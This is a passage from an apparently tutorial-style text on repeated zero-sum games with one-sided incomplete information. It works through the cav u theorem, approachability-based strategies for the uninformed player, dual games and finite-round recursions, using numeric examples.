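Over a long game, knowing the state raises player 1's average payoff per round by 1/4 in Game 1, 0 in Game 2 and 1 in Game 3, compared with a game in which neither player knows it. The single-round column shows the result of concavifying the wrong function, the single-round value with an informed player. That function is already concave in the prior, so concavifying it changes nothing and gives 1/2 in Game 2 and 2 in Game 3, both too high.

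### Why the value is cav u

Proving the theorem requires showing that player 1 can guarantee cav u(p) and that player 2 can stop player 1 from getting more.

To guarantee cav u(p), player 1 can choose plan s as in the splitting lemma, using the best split. Suppose player 2 is even told which plan was chosen. Player 2's belief becomes p_s and stays there, because from then on player 1 plays the same way in every state. Player 1's expected payoff in each round is then at least u(p_s). Averaged over the plans, this is Σ_s λ_s u(p_s), which equals cav u(p). Player 2 cannot do better without being told the plan. The guarantee holds in every round, so the value v_T(p) of the game with T rounds is at least cav u(p) for every T.

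The other half is harder, because player 1 may use the state a little in every round. Renault gives a proof that measures how much player 1 can gain this way. The proof allows player 1 any strategy and assumes that player 2 knows it. Before each round, player 2 computes the current belief p_t and plays the mixture of columns that is optimal in the averaged game at p_t.

The belief cannot keep moving by a fixed amount forever. Its expected change is always zero, so for each state k the expected squares of its changes add up to the expected square of p_T(k) minus p(k)². Since p_T(k) lies between 0 and 1, its square is at most p_T(k), which on average equals p(k). The squared changes therefore add up to at most p(k) − p(k)² = p(k)(1 − p(k)) on average. With a prior of 1/2, this limit is 1/4, so player 1 can shift the belief in a state by 0.1 in at most 25 rounds on average, because each shift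 adds 0.01 to the sum. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the expected size of the change in p(k), averaged over T rounds, is at most √(p(k)(1 − p(k))) / √T.

How far the belief moves is also an exact measure of how much player 1 uses the state. Let x_k be player 1's mixture of rows in state k this round, and let x̄ be the average of these mixtures, weighted by the current belief. After row i, Bayes' rule changes the belief in state k from p(k) to p(k) x_k(i) / x̄(i). The expected size of the change, added over all states, is

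Σ_i x̄(i) Σ_k |p(k) x_k(i) / x̄(i) − p(k)| = Σ_k p(k) Σ_i |x_k(i) − x̄(i)|.

The right side is the average distance between what player 1 does in a state and what player 1 does overall.

If player 1 played x̄ in every state, the play would reveal nothing, and because player 2 is playing optimally at p_t, the payoff would be at most u(p_t). Playing x_k instead adds at most M Σ_i |x_k(i) − x̄(i)| in state k, where M is the largest absolute payoff. The expected payoff of the round is therefore at most u(p_t) plus M times the expected change in the belief.

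Finally, u(p_t) is never above cav u(p_t). The average of p_t is the prior and cav u is concave, so the average of cav u(p_t) is at most cav u(p). Putting the pieces together over T rounds gives

cav u(p) ≤ v_T(p) ≤ cav u(p) + M Σ_k √(p(k)(1 − p(k))) / √T.

With two equally likely states the sum of square roots is 1, so the error term is M/√T. Game 2 has M = 1, so its value per round over 100 rounds lies between 0.25 and 0.35. Game 3 has M = 4, so the game must last at least 1,600 rounds for the bound to guarantee a value within 0.1 of the limit. The bound is often loose. For a single round of Game 3 it is 5, while the true value is 2.

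The proof let player 2 know player 1's strategy, which is enough to bound v_T(p). But player 2 still needs a strategy that works without knowing player 1's strategy or how long the game will last. Renault has player 2 divide the game into blocks of T rounds, for a large fixed T, and play an optimal strategy for the T-round game in each, forgetting the earlier blocks. Player 1 remembers them but cannot average more than v_T(p) in any block, because player 2's strategy guarantees this however player 1 uses the state. With T large enough, player 2 holds the long-run average as close to cav u(p) as desired.

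For any small error, each player thus has a strategy that guarantees cav u(p) to within that error in every game that is long enough. Game theorists call this number the uniform value. It also applies when the players discount later rounds, provided they are patient enough. *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (Neyman, 2026) shows that in a related class of games, whenever a uniform value exists, the players have strategies that stay nearly optimal under small changes in how they weight the rounds.

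Player 2's block strategy is clumsy, and the next section builds a more direct one. Player 1's strategy is already simple, because player 1 uses the state only in the lottery at the start. Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025), in *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side*, explain that revealing information in several stages would not help, because player 2 could wait until the last stage and play well from then on, and the earlier rounds would not affect the long-run payoff. They prove that player 1 can guarantee cav u(p), and no more, for many long-run payoffs besides the average, although some of these games have no value.

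### When the informed player moves first

The error term arises because player 2 chooses a column using the belief from before the current round. If player 1 moves first in each round and player 2 sees the row before replying, the error disappears, so Ponssard and Zamir's result for such games is exact for any number of rounds. They also constructed optimal strategies for both players.

The argument above is shorter in this case because player 2's belief already includes whatever the row revealed when player 2 replies. Player 2 replies as well as possible at that updated belief. Player 1 could get the same payoff at that belief by playing the row in every state, so the round's payoff is at most u of the updated belief. The average over all rounds is therefore at most cav u(p), with no extra term.

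The function u must also be computed for the game with this order of moves. In the betting game of the previous section, with a pot of 1 and a bet of 1, let p be the probability of a winning hand. If player 1 does not know the hand, checking gives player 1 p. Betting gives player 1 1 if player 2 folds and 3p − 1 if player 2 calls, and player 2 chooses the reply that gives player 1 less. So u(p) is p up to p = 1/2, 3p − 1 from there to p = 2/3, and 1 after that. The string runs straight from 0 at p = 0 to 1 at p = 2/3. At a prior of 1/2 its height is 0.75, the value found earlier for one hand.

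Suppose the players bet on the same hidden hand a hundred times and settle up only at the end. Player 1 bluffs with half of the losing hands, as before, but decides whether to bluff only once, in the first round. With either kind of hand, player 1 then repeats the first move, bet or check, in every later round. Player 2's belief that the hand is a winning one stays at 2/3 after a bet or 0 after a check, and player 1 averages 0.75 a round. If player 1 instead decided each round whether to bluff, the first check would reveal the losing hand.

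### Computing the concavification

With two states a solver can draw u and read off the string. With more states the graph is a surface over a triangle or a higher-dimensional shape, and the solver needs an algorithm. Gilpin and Sandholm (2008), in *Solving two-person zero-sum repeated games of incomplete information*, gave the first one. With K states, they write the problem as a choice of K + 1 beliefs p_s and weights λ_s:

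maximise Σ_s λ_s u(p_s), subject to Σ_s λ_s p_s = p.

K beliefs are always enough. Finding the best split is hard because the constraint multiplies unknown weights by unknown beliefs, which makes the problem non-convex. A search can therefore get stuck at a split that no small change improves, even though a quite different split does better. Each u(p_s) is also the solution to a separate linear program.

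Joint probabilities made the one-round game a linear program, but they do not do the same for this one. They remove the multiplication from the constraint, but player 1 must now use the same mixture of rows in every state once the plan is fixed, and that requirement multiplies unknowns again. Gilpin and Sandholm cite a game by Aumann and Maschler in which player 1's only optimal play uses irrational probabilities. A linear program with rational coefficients always has a rational solution, so no linear program built from the payoffs by ordinary arithmetic can be exact in general.

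Their algorithm fixes the beliefs in advance by listing all those whose entries are multiples of 1/C for some whole number C. It computes u at each belief with a linear program, then solves one more linear program, which is easy because only the weights are unknown. The solution also gives player 1's strategy through the splitting formula.

For Game 3 with C = 4, the listed beliefs are 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1, where u equals 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0. The last program puts weight 1/2 on each peak and returns the exact value, 1. With C = 10, neither peak is on the list, and the program returns only 0.8, for instance by splitting between the beliefs 0.2 and 0.8. A finer grid can therefore give a worse answer, but the answer is never too high, because player 1 can carry out every split over the listed beliefs.

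Gilpin and Sandholm scale the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1 and set C = 1/ε to get within ε of the value. This makes the list of beliefs fine enough for two or three states. With more states, small errors in many entries of the belief can add up, so the safe choice is C = K/ε, which they use in one of their lemmas. Their proof also needs a repair, because it rounds each ideal belief to the nearest one on the list, and the rounded beliefs may no longer average to the prior. Splitting each ideal belief among the listed beliefs that surround it keeps their average equal to the prior.

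The number of linear programs grows quickly with the number of states. At ε = 0.01, two states require 101 linear programs and three states require 5,151, while five states with C = 500 require about 2.7 billion. For a fixed number of states, the running time is polynomial in the number of actions and in 1/ε, so games with few states and many actions are manageable.

Much of this difficulty is unavoidable. Conitzer, Deng and Dughmi, in *Bayesian Repeated Zero-Sum Games with Persistent State, with Application to Security Games*, base an algorithm on the known result that solving the repeated game amounts to solving a game played once, before which a sender who knows the state shows both players a public signal. Choosing the best signals is the same task as choosing the best split. *Honest signaling in zero-sum games is hard; and lying is even harder!* (2015) proves that even finding signals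 within some fixed small error of the best takes more than polynomial time, assuming the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that certain logic problems take exponential time. The result applies when the number of states grows along with the number of actions.

### Two opponents watching the same play

The theorem assumes a single opponent. *Information Spillover in Multiple Zero-Sum Games* (Pahl, 2023) studies an informed player who plays separate games against two uninformed opponents at the same time, when everyone sees all the actions. His example is the United States negotiating with Russia and Iran when it wants to hide the size of its arsenal from Russia and show it to Iran.

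In the main example, player 1 plays Game 2 against player 2 and Game 3 against player 3. Both games depend on the same state, which is a or b with probability 1/2 each and which only player 1 knows. Played separately, the games are worth 1/4 and 1, for a total of 5/4. Player 1 does best in Game 2 by hiding the state and in Game 3 by revealing part of it through a lottery. But player 2 also sees the result of the lottery, which moves player 2's probability of state a to 1/4 or 3/4. Game 2 is worth only 3/16 at either probability, so the total falls to 19/16. If player 1 hides the state from both opponents, player 1 gets 0 from Game 3 and the total is 1/4.

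Adding the two non-revealing values at each belief and concavifying the sum gives what player 1 can guarantee. In this example the sum is largest at the beliefs 1/4 and 3/4, so the most player 1 can guarantee is 19/16.

Player 1 may still get 5/4, but only with the opponents' cooperation. Suppose player 1 plays Top in every round of Game 3 and player 3 alternates between Right and Middle. The payoffs alternate between 2 and 0 in state a, and between −2 and 4 in state b, so player 1 averages 1 in both states without revealing anything. Player 1 can meanwhile play Game 2 as if it were the only game and average 1/4. If anyone departs from the agreed sequence, the others switch to strategies that make the departure unprofitable. No player therefore gains by changing strategy alone, which makes this an equilibrium. Pahl shows that player 1's equilibrium payoffs in this example fill the range from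 19/16 to 5/4.

Player 3 has no strict reason to cooperate, since playing the ordinary optimal strategy for Game 3 would also lose 1 a round. A player 1 who wants a guarantee should therefore count on 19/16.

In another of Pahl's examples, cooperation cannot help. Player 1 again plays Game 2 against one opponent. In the game against the other opponent, Top gives player 1 a payoff of 1 in state a and −1 in state b, Bottom gives the reverse, and the opponent's action makes no difference. Played separately, Game 2 has value 1/4 and the other game has value 1. But to get 1 in the other game, player 1 has to play the row that matches the state in almost every round. The opponent in Game 2 learns the state from this, and player 1 gets 0 there. Every equilibrium therefore gives player 1 a total of 1.

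## How the uninformed player limits the loss

In the proof that player 1 cannot get more than cav u(p) in a long game, player 2 replies to the current belief. In actual play, player 2 has to guess player 1's strategy to compute that belief, and player 1 can exploit a wrong guess. Playing in blocks avoids the guess but is clumsy, and player 2 can hold the loss to cav u(p) more directly.

### Why tracking beliefs is not safe

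Game 3 shows how costly a wrong guess can be. Here are its payoffs again, written as pairs for states a and b.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | (4, 0) | (0, 4) | (2, −2) |
| **Bottom** | (4, 0) | (0, 4) | (−2, 2) |

Suppose the prior probability of state a is 1/2 and player 2 expects player 1 to use the optimal lottery. Player 2's belief that the state is a then moves to 3/4 after Top and 1/4 after Bottom. By answering Top with Middle and Bottom with Left, player 2 has an expected loss of 1 per round.

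If player 1 does the reverse, playing Bottom in every round in state a and Top in every round in state b, player 2 answers Bottom with Left and Top with Middle. Player 2 then loses 4 a round in either state, the largest number in the matrices. Player 2 gets no warning, because nobody announces the payoffs and the rows look just as they would under the expected lottery.

Right is also an optimal answer at both beliefs. But if player 2 always chooses it, player 1 can win 2 a round by playing Top in state a and Bottom in state b. Choosing Middle and Right with probability 1/2 each is a safe answer to Top, since player 2's expected loss is exactly 1 in both states. At a belief of 3/4, however, all three answers look equally good.

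Castellon Koltun and colleagues point out the same weakness in the belief-based reply they use in their proof. The reply works against one known strategy of player 1, and player 2 may have no single strategy that is good against all of player 1's strategies.

Ignoring the rows does not work either. The mixture (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) over Left, Middle and Right is optimal in a single round of Game 3. If player 2 repeats it in every round, player 2 loses 2 in state a and 0 in state b against Top, and 0 in state a and 2 in state b against Bottom. Player 1 can therefore get 2 per round by always playing Top in state a and Bottom in state b. Every other fixed mixture concedes the same average, because if player 2 plays the columns with probabilities L, M and R, player 1 gets 4L + 2R in state a and 4M + 2R in state b, which average 2(L + M + R) = 2. Player 2 has to react to the rows, but without treating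 them as evidence about the state.

### A ceiling for every state

After each round, player 2 can use the matrices to work out what the payoff would be in state a and what it would be in state b. Only one of these is the actual payoff, but player 2 can keep a running average of each and try to hold both averages below a ceiling. If the average payoff in every state k stays below its ceiling c_k, the expected loss is at most Σ_k p_k c_k, as with the ceilings in a single round.

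The ceilings cannot be arbitrarily low, because Player 1 can ignore the state and play the mixture that is optimal at any belief q. This guarantees that the payoffs, weighted by q, average at least u(q), so the ceilings must satisfy Σ_k q_k c_k ≥ u(q) at every q. Player 2 also wants Σ_k p_k c_k to equal cav u(p) at the prior p. With two states, a straight line that touches the graph of cav u at the prior and never passes below it meets both requirements. Its heights at the beliefs "certainly a" and "certainly b" are the ceilings for states a and b.

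- In Game 3 at a prior of 1/2, cav u is flat at height 1, so the ceilings are (1, 1).
- In Game 3 at a prior of 1/8 on state a, cav u rises along the line 4p, so the ceilings are (4, 0). Player 2 meets them by playing Left for ever, and loses 1/2. Aiming for (1, 1) here would cost about 1.
- In Game 2, where u(p) = p(1 − p) is curved, the tangent at a prior of 1/4 gives the ceilings 9/16 and 1/16. Their weighted average is 3/16, which is u(1/4).

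At a corner of cav u, such as the prior of 1/4 in Game 3, several lines touch the graph and player 2 can use any of them.

### Blackwell's condition

The remaining step is to show that player 2 can keep all the averages under their ceilings at once. In 1956 David Blackwell studied repeated games in which each round's payoff is a vector (a list of numbers), and asked which sets a player can force the average vector into. A set C is approachable by player 2 if, for every ε > 0, player 2 has a strategy that brings the expected distance between the average vector and C below ε in every sufficiently long game, whatever player 1 does.

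Suppose the average vector g is outside C, and let z be the point of C nearest to g. Draw the line through z perpendicular to the segment from g to z (with more than two states, a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent). Blackwell's condition is that for every such g, player 2 has a mixture of columns that puts the next round's expected payoff on this line or on the side away from g, whichever row player 1 picks. If the condition holds, C is approachable.

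For the ceilings, C is the set of vectors in which no entry exceeds its ceiling. The nearest point to g is found by cutting every entry that is too high down to its ceiling. Let e_k be the overshoot in state k, which is g_k − c_k if this is positive and 0 otherwise. Write G_k(i, y) for the expected payoff in state k when player 1 plays row i and player 2 uses the mixture y. The condition then says

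Σ_k e_k (G_k(i, y) − c_k) ≤ 0 for every row i.

Dividing the overshoots by their sum gives weights q_k that add up to 1. If player 2 plays the mixture that is optimal in the averaged game at q, the payoff weighted by q is at most u(q). The ceilings were chosen so that u(q) ≤ Σ_k q_k c_k, so the condition holds. The weights depend only on where player 2's losses have exceeded the ceilings so far. Unlike a belief, they require no assumption about player 1's strategy, so bluffing cannot make them wrong.

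This gives player 2 the following strategy.

1. Find the ceilings from a line that touches cav u at the prior.
2. After each round, update the average payoff in every state.
3. If no average exceeds its ceiling, play anything.
4. Otherwise, turn the overshoots into weights q and play a mixture that is optimal in the averaged game at q.

For a convex set such as C, Blackwell's condition holds exactly when player 2 could always keep the expected loss in C in a single round if told player 1's mixture of rows beforehand. In Game 3, if player 1 plays Top with probability x, player 2 can make the expected loss exactly (1, 1) by playing Left, Middle and Right with probabilities (1 − x)/2, x/2 and 1/2. This shows that (1, 1) is attainable, but it does not give player 2 a strategy, because the reply depends on x, which player 2 never learns in advance.

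### The size of the error

The strategy's error comes from following the distance between the average vector and C. Let d_t be this distance after t rounds, g_t the average vector, z the point of C nearest to it, and v the payoff vector of round t + 1. The new average is (t g_t + v)/(t + 1). Since z belongs to C, the new distance is at most the distance from the new average to z, and so

(t + 1)² d_{t+1}² ≤ t² d_t² + |v − z|² + 2t (g_t − z) · (v − z).

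By Blackwell's condition, the last term is at most 0 on average. The condition also ensures that the average of |v − z|² is at most the average of |v − g_t|². That average is at most 4M², where M is the length of the longest payoff vector, because neither v nor g_t is longer than M. So t² d_t² grows by at most 4M² a round on average. After T rounds, the average of T² d_T² is at most 4M²T, so the expected distance d_T is at most 2M/√T.

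No state's average exceeds its ceiling by more than the distance to C. Weighting the states by the prior gives player 2's guarantee:

expected loss per round ≤ Σ_k p_k c_k + 2M/√T = cav u(p) + 2M/√T.

Kohlberg (1975), in *Optimal strategies in repeated games with incomplete information*, used approachability in this way to construct an optimal strategy for the uninformed player. The proof given here follows Renault, who also shows that the distance goes to zero with probability 1, not only on average.

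### The defence in Game 3

In Game 3 the longest payoff vector is (4, 0), so M = 4 and the guarantee is 1 + 8/√T. This guarantee is 1.8 after 100 rounds and comes within 0.1 of the value after 6,400 rounds. A careful player 2 can do far better than it.

Suppose player 2 opens with (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) and player 1 plays Top. The average losses are (2, 0), and only state a is over its ceiling. Step 4 then puts all the weight on state a, where the optimal column is Middle. The losses from Middle are (0, 4), which moves the averages to (1, 2). State b is now over its ceiling, so player 2 plays Left, and the averages become (2, 1.33). The strategy still works, but it swings back and forth between the two states.

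Blackwell's condition only requires the weighted payoff to stay at or below the weighted ceiling, so player 2 can use a gentler reply. The mixture (0, 1/2, 1/2) gives payoffs of (1, 1) against Top and (−1, 3) against Bottom, which satisfies the condition whenever state a is over its ceiling by at least as much as state b. The mirror image (1/2, 0, 1/2) gives (3, −1) against Top and (1, 1) against Bottom, and works when state b is over its ceiling by at least as much as state a. In the table, player 1 plays Top four times, Bottom three times and then Top again, and the payoffs are averaged over player 2's random choice of column.

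| Round | Row | Player 2's mixture | Payoff in a, b | Average in a | Average in b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Top | (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) | 2, 0 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Top | (0, 1/2, 1/2) | 1, 1 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Top | (0, 1/2, 1/2) | 1, 1 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 4 | Top | (0, 1/2, 1/2) | 1, 1 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 5 | Bottom | (0, 1/2, 1/2) | −1, 3 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| 6 | Bottom | (1/2, 0, 1/2) | 1, 1 | 0.83 | 1.17 |
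| 7 | Bottom | (1/2, 0, 1/2) | 1, 1 | 0.86 | 1.14 |
| 8 | Top | (1/2, 0, 1/2) | 3, −1 | 1.13 | 0.88 |

A run of Tops brings both averages back towards 1. When player 1 switches rows, the higher total moves to the other state, but after any number of rounds the total is 1 above the number of rounds in one state and 1 below it in the other. Player 2 therefore loses at most 1 + 1/T a round on average over T rounds, or 1.01 over 100 rounds.

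Player 2 cannot keep the average payoffs below ceilings that are too low. Suppose the ceilings are (1, 0.5). If player 1 always plays Bottom, the two states' averages, weighted by a belief of 1/4 on state a, come to at least 1. The ceilings allow only 0.625 at that belief, so however long the game lasts, at least one state's average exceeds its ceiling by at least 0.375.

### The dual game

The ceilings suit a long game of unknown length. If both players know the game will last exactly T rounds, player 2 can remove the error. Bernard De Meyer introduced the dual game for this purpose in *Repeated Games, Duality and the Central Limit Theorem*.

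In the dual game player 1 chooses the state, in place of nature, and pays a price x_k for choosing state k. Player 2 knows the prices but does not see the choice. The players then play the T rounds as usual, and player 1's final payoff is the total from the rounds minus the price. Let V_T(p) be the value of the original game, counted as a total over T rounds, and D_T(x) the value of the dual game. They are related by

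D_T(x) = max over p of [V_T(p) − Σ_k p_k x_k],

V_T(p) = min over x of [D_T(x) + Σ_k p_k x_k].

The first formula holds because player 1 can choose the state at random with any probabilities p, which amounts to playing the original game with prior p and paying the expected price. It implies that V_T(p) is at most D_T(x) + Σ_k p_k x_k for every x. Because V_T is concave, some straight line (or plane) touches its graph at p and never goes below it, and the prices given by that line make the two sides equal. Functions related in this way are called convex conjugates, or Fenchel conjugates. *“Cav u” and the Dual Game* gives another proof of Aumann and Maschler's theorem based on this relation.

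A good strategy for player 2 in the dual game is also good in the original game. If it keeps player 1's total payoff minus x_k to at most D_T(x) in every state k, then the total payoff in state k is at most D_T(x) + x_k. At the prior p, the expected total is therefore at most D_T(x) + Σ_k p_k x_k, which equals V_T(p) for the right choice of x.

### Replacing the belief with an allowance

Dual games can be solved one round at a time. Suppose player 2 uses the mixture y and player 1 plays row i. In state k player 1 has then collected G_k(i, y) on average, so what remains is a dual game with one round fewer and the prices x_k − G_k(i, y). Player 1 chooses both the state and the row, and so can pick the row that leads to the best remaining game. This gives the recursion

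D_n(x) = min over y of max over i of D_{n−1}(x − G(i, y)), with D_0(x) = −min over k of x_k.

The vector x replaces the belief and gives the amount player 2 is still allowed to lose in each state. Player 2 can update it from player 1's rows and player 2's own mixtures, without knowing how player 1 chooses. Gensbittel and Oliu-Barton (2014), in *Optimal strategies in repeated games with incomplete information*, explain why player 2 needs x instead of the belief. The ordinary recursion for V_T uses beliefs, which depend on player 1's strategy. Only player 1 knows that strategy, so the recursion yields optimal strategies only for player 1.

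*Security Strategies of Both Players in Asymmetric Information Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (Li, Langbort and Shamma, 2017) uses the same vector with the opposite sign and calls it the regret. The regret is added to player 1's payoff, so each round's payoffs add to it instead of reducing an allowance. A solver who combines formulas from different papers has to check which sign convention each one uses. This regret also differs from the regret in "no-regret" learning, which is what a decision-maker would have gained by sticking to one action throughout. Renault shows that approachability can also make the regret in no-regret learning vanish.

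The starting allowance has to match the prior. It is the slope of V_T at the prior, read off as the heights of the touching line, just as for the ceilings. It is also the most that player 1 can collect in each state against an optimal strategy of player 2. Li and Shamma (2017) prove this for discounted games in *Efficient Strategy Computation in Zero-Sum Asymmetric Repeated Games*. A linear program for player 2's strategy produces these numbers as a by-product. With this choice D_T(x) is 0, which is a useful check on a computation.

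Take Game 3 with two rounds and a prior of 1/2. The starting allowance is (2, 2).

- Player 2 plays Right. If player 1 plays Top, this costs (2, −2) and leaves (0, 4). If player 1 plays Bottom, it leaves (4, 0).
- With (0, 4) left, player 2 plays Middle, which costs (0, 4) against either row. With (4, 0) left, player 2 plays Left, which costs (4, 0).

The allowance ends at (0, 0) in every case, so player 1 collects exactly 2 over the two rounds in either state, or 1 a round. If player 2 instead opens with (1/4, 1/4, 1/2), the optimal mixture for one round, and player 1 plays Top, the remaining allowance is (0, 2). Even with the best reply, player 2's loss in the second round can exceed that allowance by 1, so player 2 can lose up to 3 over the two rounds.

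Player 2 can also repeat the two-round plan forever, losing exactly 1 per round on average after every even number of rounds. Renault proves that the value per round never rises as the game gets longer, and it is never below cav u. So the value of Game 3 at this prior is 1 for every length of two rounds or more, although the general bound allows a much higher value.

### Which construction to use

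Both constructions require the payoff matrices, the prior and a view of every row that player 1 plays. Neither requires player 1's strategy.

| | Ceilings | Dual game |
|---|---|---|
| Computed in advance | u at all beliefs, and a line touching cav u at the prior | the dual value for each number of rounds left, and the starting allowance |
| Updated during play | average payoff in each state so far | allowance left in each state |
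| Length of the game | long, and possibly unknown | known |
| Possible loss above the value | up to 2M/√T a round | none |

The ceilings are easier to compute than a strategy from the dual game, since u comes from one-round games. They let player 2 play anything while all the averages are low enough. This makes little difference over a thousand rounds but can matter over two, as the opening in Game 3 shows. The dual game determines every move, but the computation grows with the number of rounds, and the resulting strategy is optimal only for that number of rounds.

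Games without a fixed end can be handled by discounting, which makes later rounds count for less by giving the payoff of round t weight λ(1 − λ)^(t−1). After each round, the allowance x becomes (x − λG(i, y))/(1 − λ), where the division rescales what is left to the remaining rounds. If λ is 0.1 and player 2 has (1, 1) left, playing Right against Top leaves about (0.89, 1.33). Li and Shamma note that the exact strategy is hard to compute because the problem is not convex. They instead cut the game off after N rounds, and each added round multiplies the error in the value by at most 1 − λ. With λ = 0.1 and 50 rounds, the error is at most about 0.5% of the largest value over all priors.

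Both methods limit player 2's loss in each state, which also limits the harm from a wrong prior. With ceilings of (1, 1) in Game 3, player 2 loses at most about 1 a round on average, whatever the true prior is. Ceilings of (4, 0) reduce this maximum if state a has probability 1/8, but raise it to 2 a round if the probability is 1/2.

The dual game also extends to games where both players have secrets. Gensbittel and Oliu-Barton give a recursion for correlated secrets and find that player 2 must then keep track of an extra weight for each state as well as the allowance. *State-Constrained Zero-Sum Differential Games with One-Sided Information* (2024) applies the same duality to players who move continuously through space.

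## Games with a fixed number of rounds

When both players know which round is the last, player 1 can reveal the state in that round without losing anything later. Player 1 can therefore usually average more than cav u(p), the value that very long games approach. Working backwards from the last round gives the exact value and the best time to reveal the state.

### The recursion

Let V_T(p) be the value of the T-round game at belief p, counted as a total, and let v_T(p) = V_T(p)/T be the average per round. With no rounds left the total is V_0(p) = 0. For longer games,

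V_{T+1}(p) = max over x of [ min over j of Σ_k p_k Σ_i x_k(i) G_k(i, j) + Σ_i x̄(i) V_T(p^i) ].

As before, x_k(i) is the probability of row i in state k, and x̄(i) is the overall probability of row i. Bayes' rule gives p^i, the belief after row i. The first part of the bracket is the payoff player 1 guarantees in the current round, and the second is the expected value of the remaining T rounds. Player 2's column appears only in the first part because it does not affect the belief, so an optimal reply to a known x is the best column for the current round.

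The recursion also shows why the average v_T(p) never rises as the game gets longer, which Renault suggests proving by induction. In a two-round game, player 1 secures at most v_1(p) in the first round, because that is the most anyone can secure in one round. The second round is worth v_1 at the new belief. Since the new beliefs average to p and v_1 is concave, the second round is worth at most v_1(p) on average. Hence v_2(p) ≤ v_1(p).

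Now suppose that v_T ≤ v_{T−1} at every belief. In the game with T + 1 rounds, the rounds after the first are worth T v_T(p^i), which is at most (T − 1) v_{T−1}(p^i) + v_T(p^i). The first round and the term (T − 1) v_{T−1}(p^i) make up a T-round game, so their sum is at most T v_T(p). The remaining term v_T(p^i) averages at most v_T(p), again by concavity. The total is therefore at most (T + 1) v_T(p), so v_{T+1}(p) ≤ v_T(p).

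### Game 2 with one to four rounds

In Game 2 the correct row is Top in state a, where it yields 1 against Left, and Bottom in state b, where it yields 1 against Right. Suppose the prior is 1/2 and player 1 plays the correct row with probability r in the first round. This guarantees an expected payoff of r/2 in that round. After seeing the row, player 2 assigns probability r to the state in which that row is correct.

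With one round, player 1 sets r = 1 and gets 1/2. At other beliefs, the value is the smaller of p and 1 − p.

In the two-round game, the second round is worth the smaller of r and 1 − r. When r is at least 1/2, the total for both rounds is r/2 + (1 − r) = 1 − r/2, which is largest at r = 1/2. Player 1 therefore chooses a row by coin toss in the first round and plays the right row in the second, for a total of 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4, or an average of 3/8 per round.

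**Three rounds.** The three-round calculation requires the two-round total at other beliefs p. The same method gives a total of 2p for p up to 1/3 and (1 + p)/2 for p between 1/3 and 1/2, and the total is symmetric around p = 1/2. If r is between 1/2 and 2/3, the first round is worth r/2 and the last two are worth 1 − r/2, so the three-round total is 1 for every r in that range. The average per round is 1/3.

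Player 1 thus has several good ways to time the disclosure over three rounds. Player 1 can toss a coin to choose the row in each of the first two rounds and play the right row in the third, which guarantees 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Player 1 can also start with r = 2/3, after which player 2 gives one of the states probability 2/3. In the second round, player 1 then plays the right row for certain if the true state is the less likely one, and tosses a coin otherwise. Either the row played reveals the state to player 2, or the belief returns to 1/2 and player 1 plays the right row in the last round. This plan guarantees 1/3 in every round.

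Player 2 can hold player 1 to an expected total of 1. In each of the first two rounds, player 2 tosses a coin to choose between Left and Right. In the third round, player 2 plays Right if player 1 has played Top twice, plays Left if player 1 has played Bottom twice, and otherwise tosses the coin again. In state a, player 1 gets an expected total of 1/2 + 1/2 + 0 = 1 by playing Top three times, and 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 by playing Bottom twice and then Top. No sequence of rows gives player 1 an expected total above 1 in either state.

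With four rounds, player 1 does better to reveal a little in the first round than to wait until the end. Playing the correct row with probability 4/7 secures 2/7 in that round, and the remaining three rounds still yield 1, because the three-round total is 1 at every belief between 3/7 and 4/7.

| Rounds | Total | Average per round | Probability of the right row in round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.500 | 1 |
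| 2 | 3/4 | 0.375 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.333 | 1/2 to 2/3 |
| 4 | 9/7 | 0.321 | 4/7 |

Player 1 would get a total of 5/4 by choosing with a coin toss in the first three of four rounds, slightly less than 9/7. The average per round falls to 1/4 in the long run.

### Forgetting player 2's past columns

In a three-round game with two rows and three columns, there are 36 possible histories before the last move, but the players need to distinguish only four, one for each sequence of rows. Player 2 chooses columns without knowing the state, so the columns reveal nothing about it. Past payoffs add to the total, and later moves cannot change them.

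Li and Shamma cite earlier proofs that each player has a security strategy that ignores the past columns. They add that if one player uses such a strategy, the other gains nothing by remembering the columns. Any reply that depends on past columns can be averaged over them without changing the probability of each row and column after every sequence of rows, so the expected payoff stays the same.

The sequence form, the standard linear program for games with several moves, assumes that players remember everything they have seen and done. A player who forgets the columns played violates that assumption, so Li and Shamma had to derive new programs. They build player 1's program from the recursion. For player 2, they remove the branches for player 2's own moves from the game tree and put expected payoffs at its ends.

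Both programs extend the ones for a single round. Write h for the rows played so far and z_k(h) for the probability that the state is k and player 1 plays the rows h. In an equivalent form, player 1 solves:

maximise Σ_h v_h, subject to

Σ_k Σ_i z_k(h, i) G_k(i, j) ≥ v_h for every h with a round still to play and every column j,

Σ_i z_k(h, i) = z_k(h), with z_k = p_k before the first round and no z_k(h) negative.

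Each sequence of rows h has its own guarantee v_h, because player 2 can choose a new column after each sequence. Under this strategy, player 1 chooses row i after h in state k with probability z_k(h, i)/z_k(h).

Player 2 chooses a mixture y_h over columns for each sequence h, and solves:

minimise Σ_k p_k w_k, subject to

Σ_t Σ_j y_{h_t}(j) G_k(i_t, j) ≤ w_k for every state k and every complete sequence of rows i_1, …, i_T,

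where h_t is the rows before round t and each y_h is a set of probabilities. The number w_k is a ceiling on what player 1 can collect in state k over the whole game.

The size of both programs grows in proportion to the number of columns, but it still grows exponentially with the number of rounds. With two rows and three columns, the players must plan for this many histories:

| Rounds | Histories of rows only | Histories of rows and columns |
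|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 43 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 12,093,235 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 7 × 10¹⁴ |

Player 2's program has three unknowns for each row history and one for each state. With two states, that makes 3,071 unknowns for ten rounds, which is easy to solve, and about 3.1 million for twenty, which is hard.

### Blocking a channel

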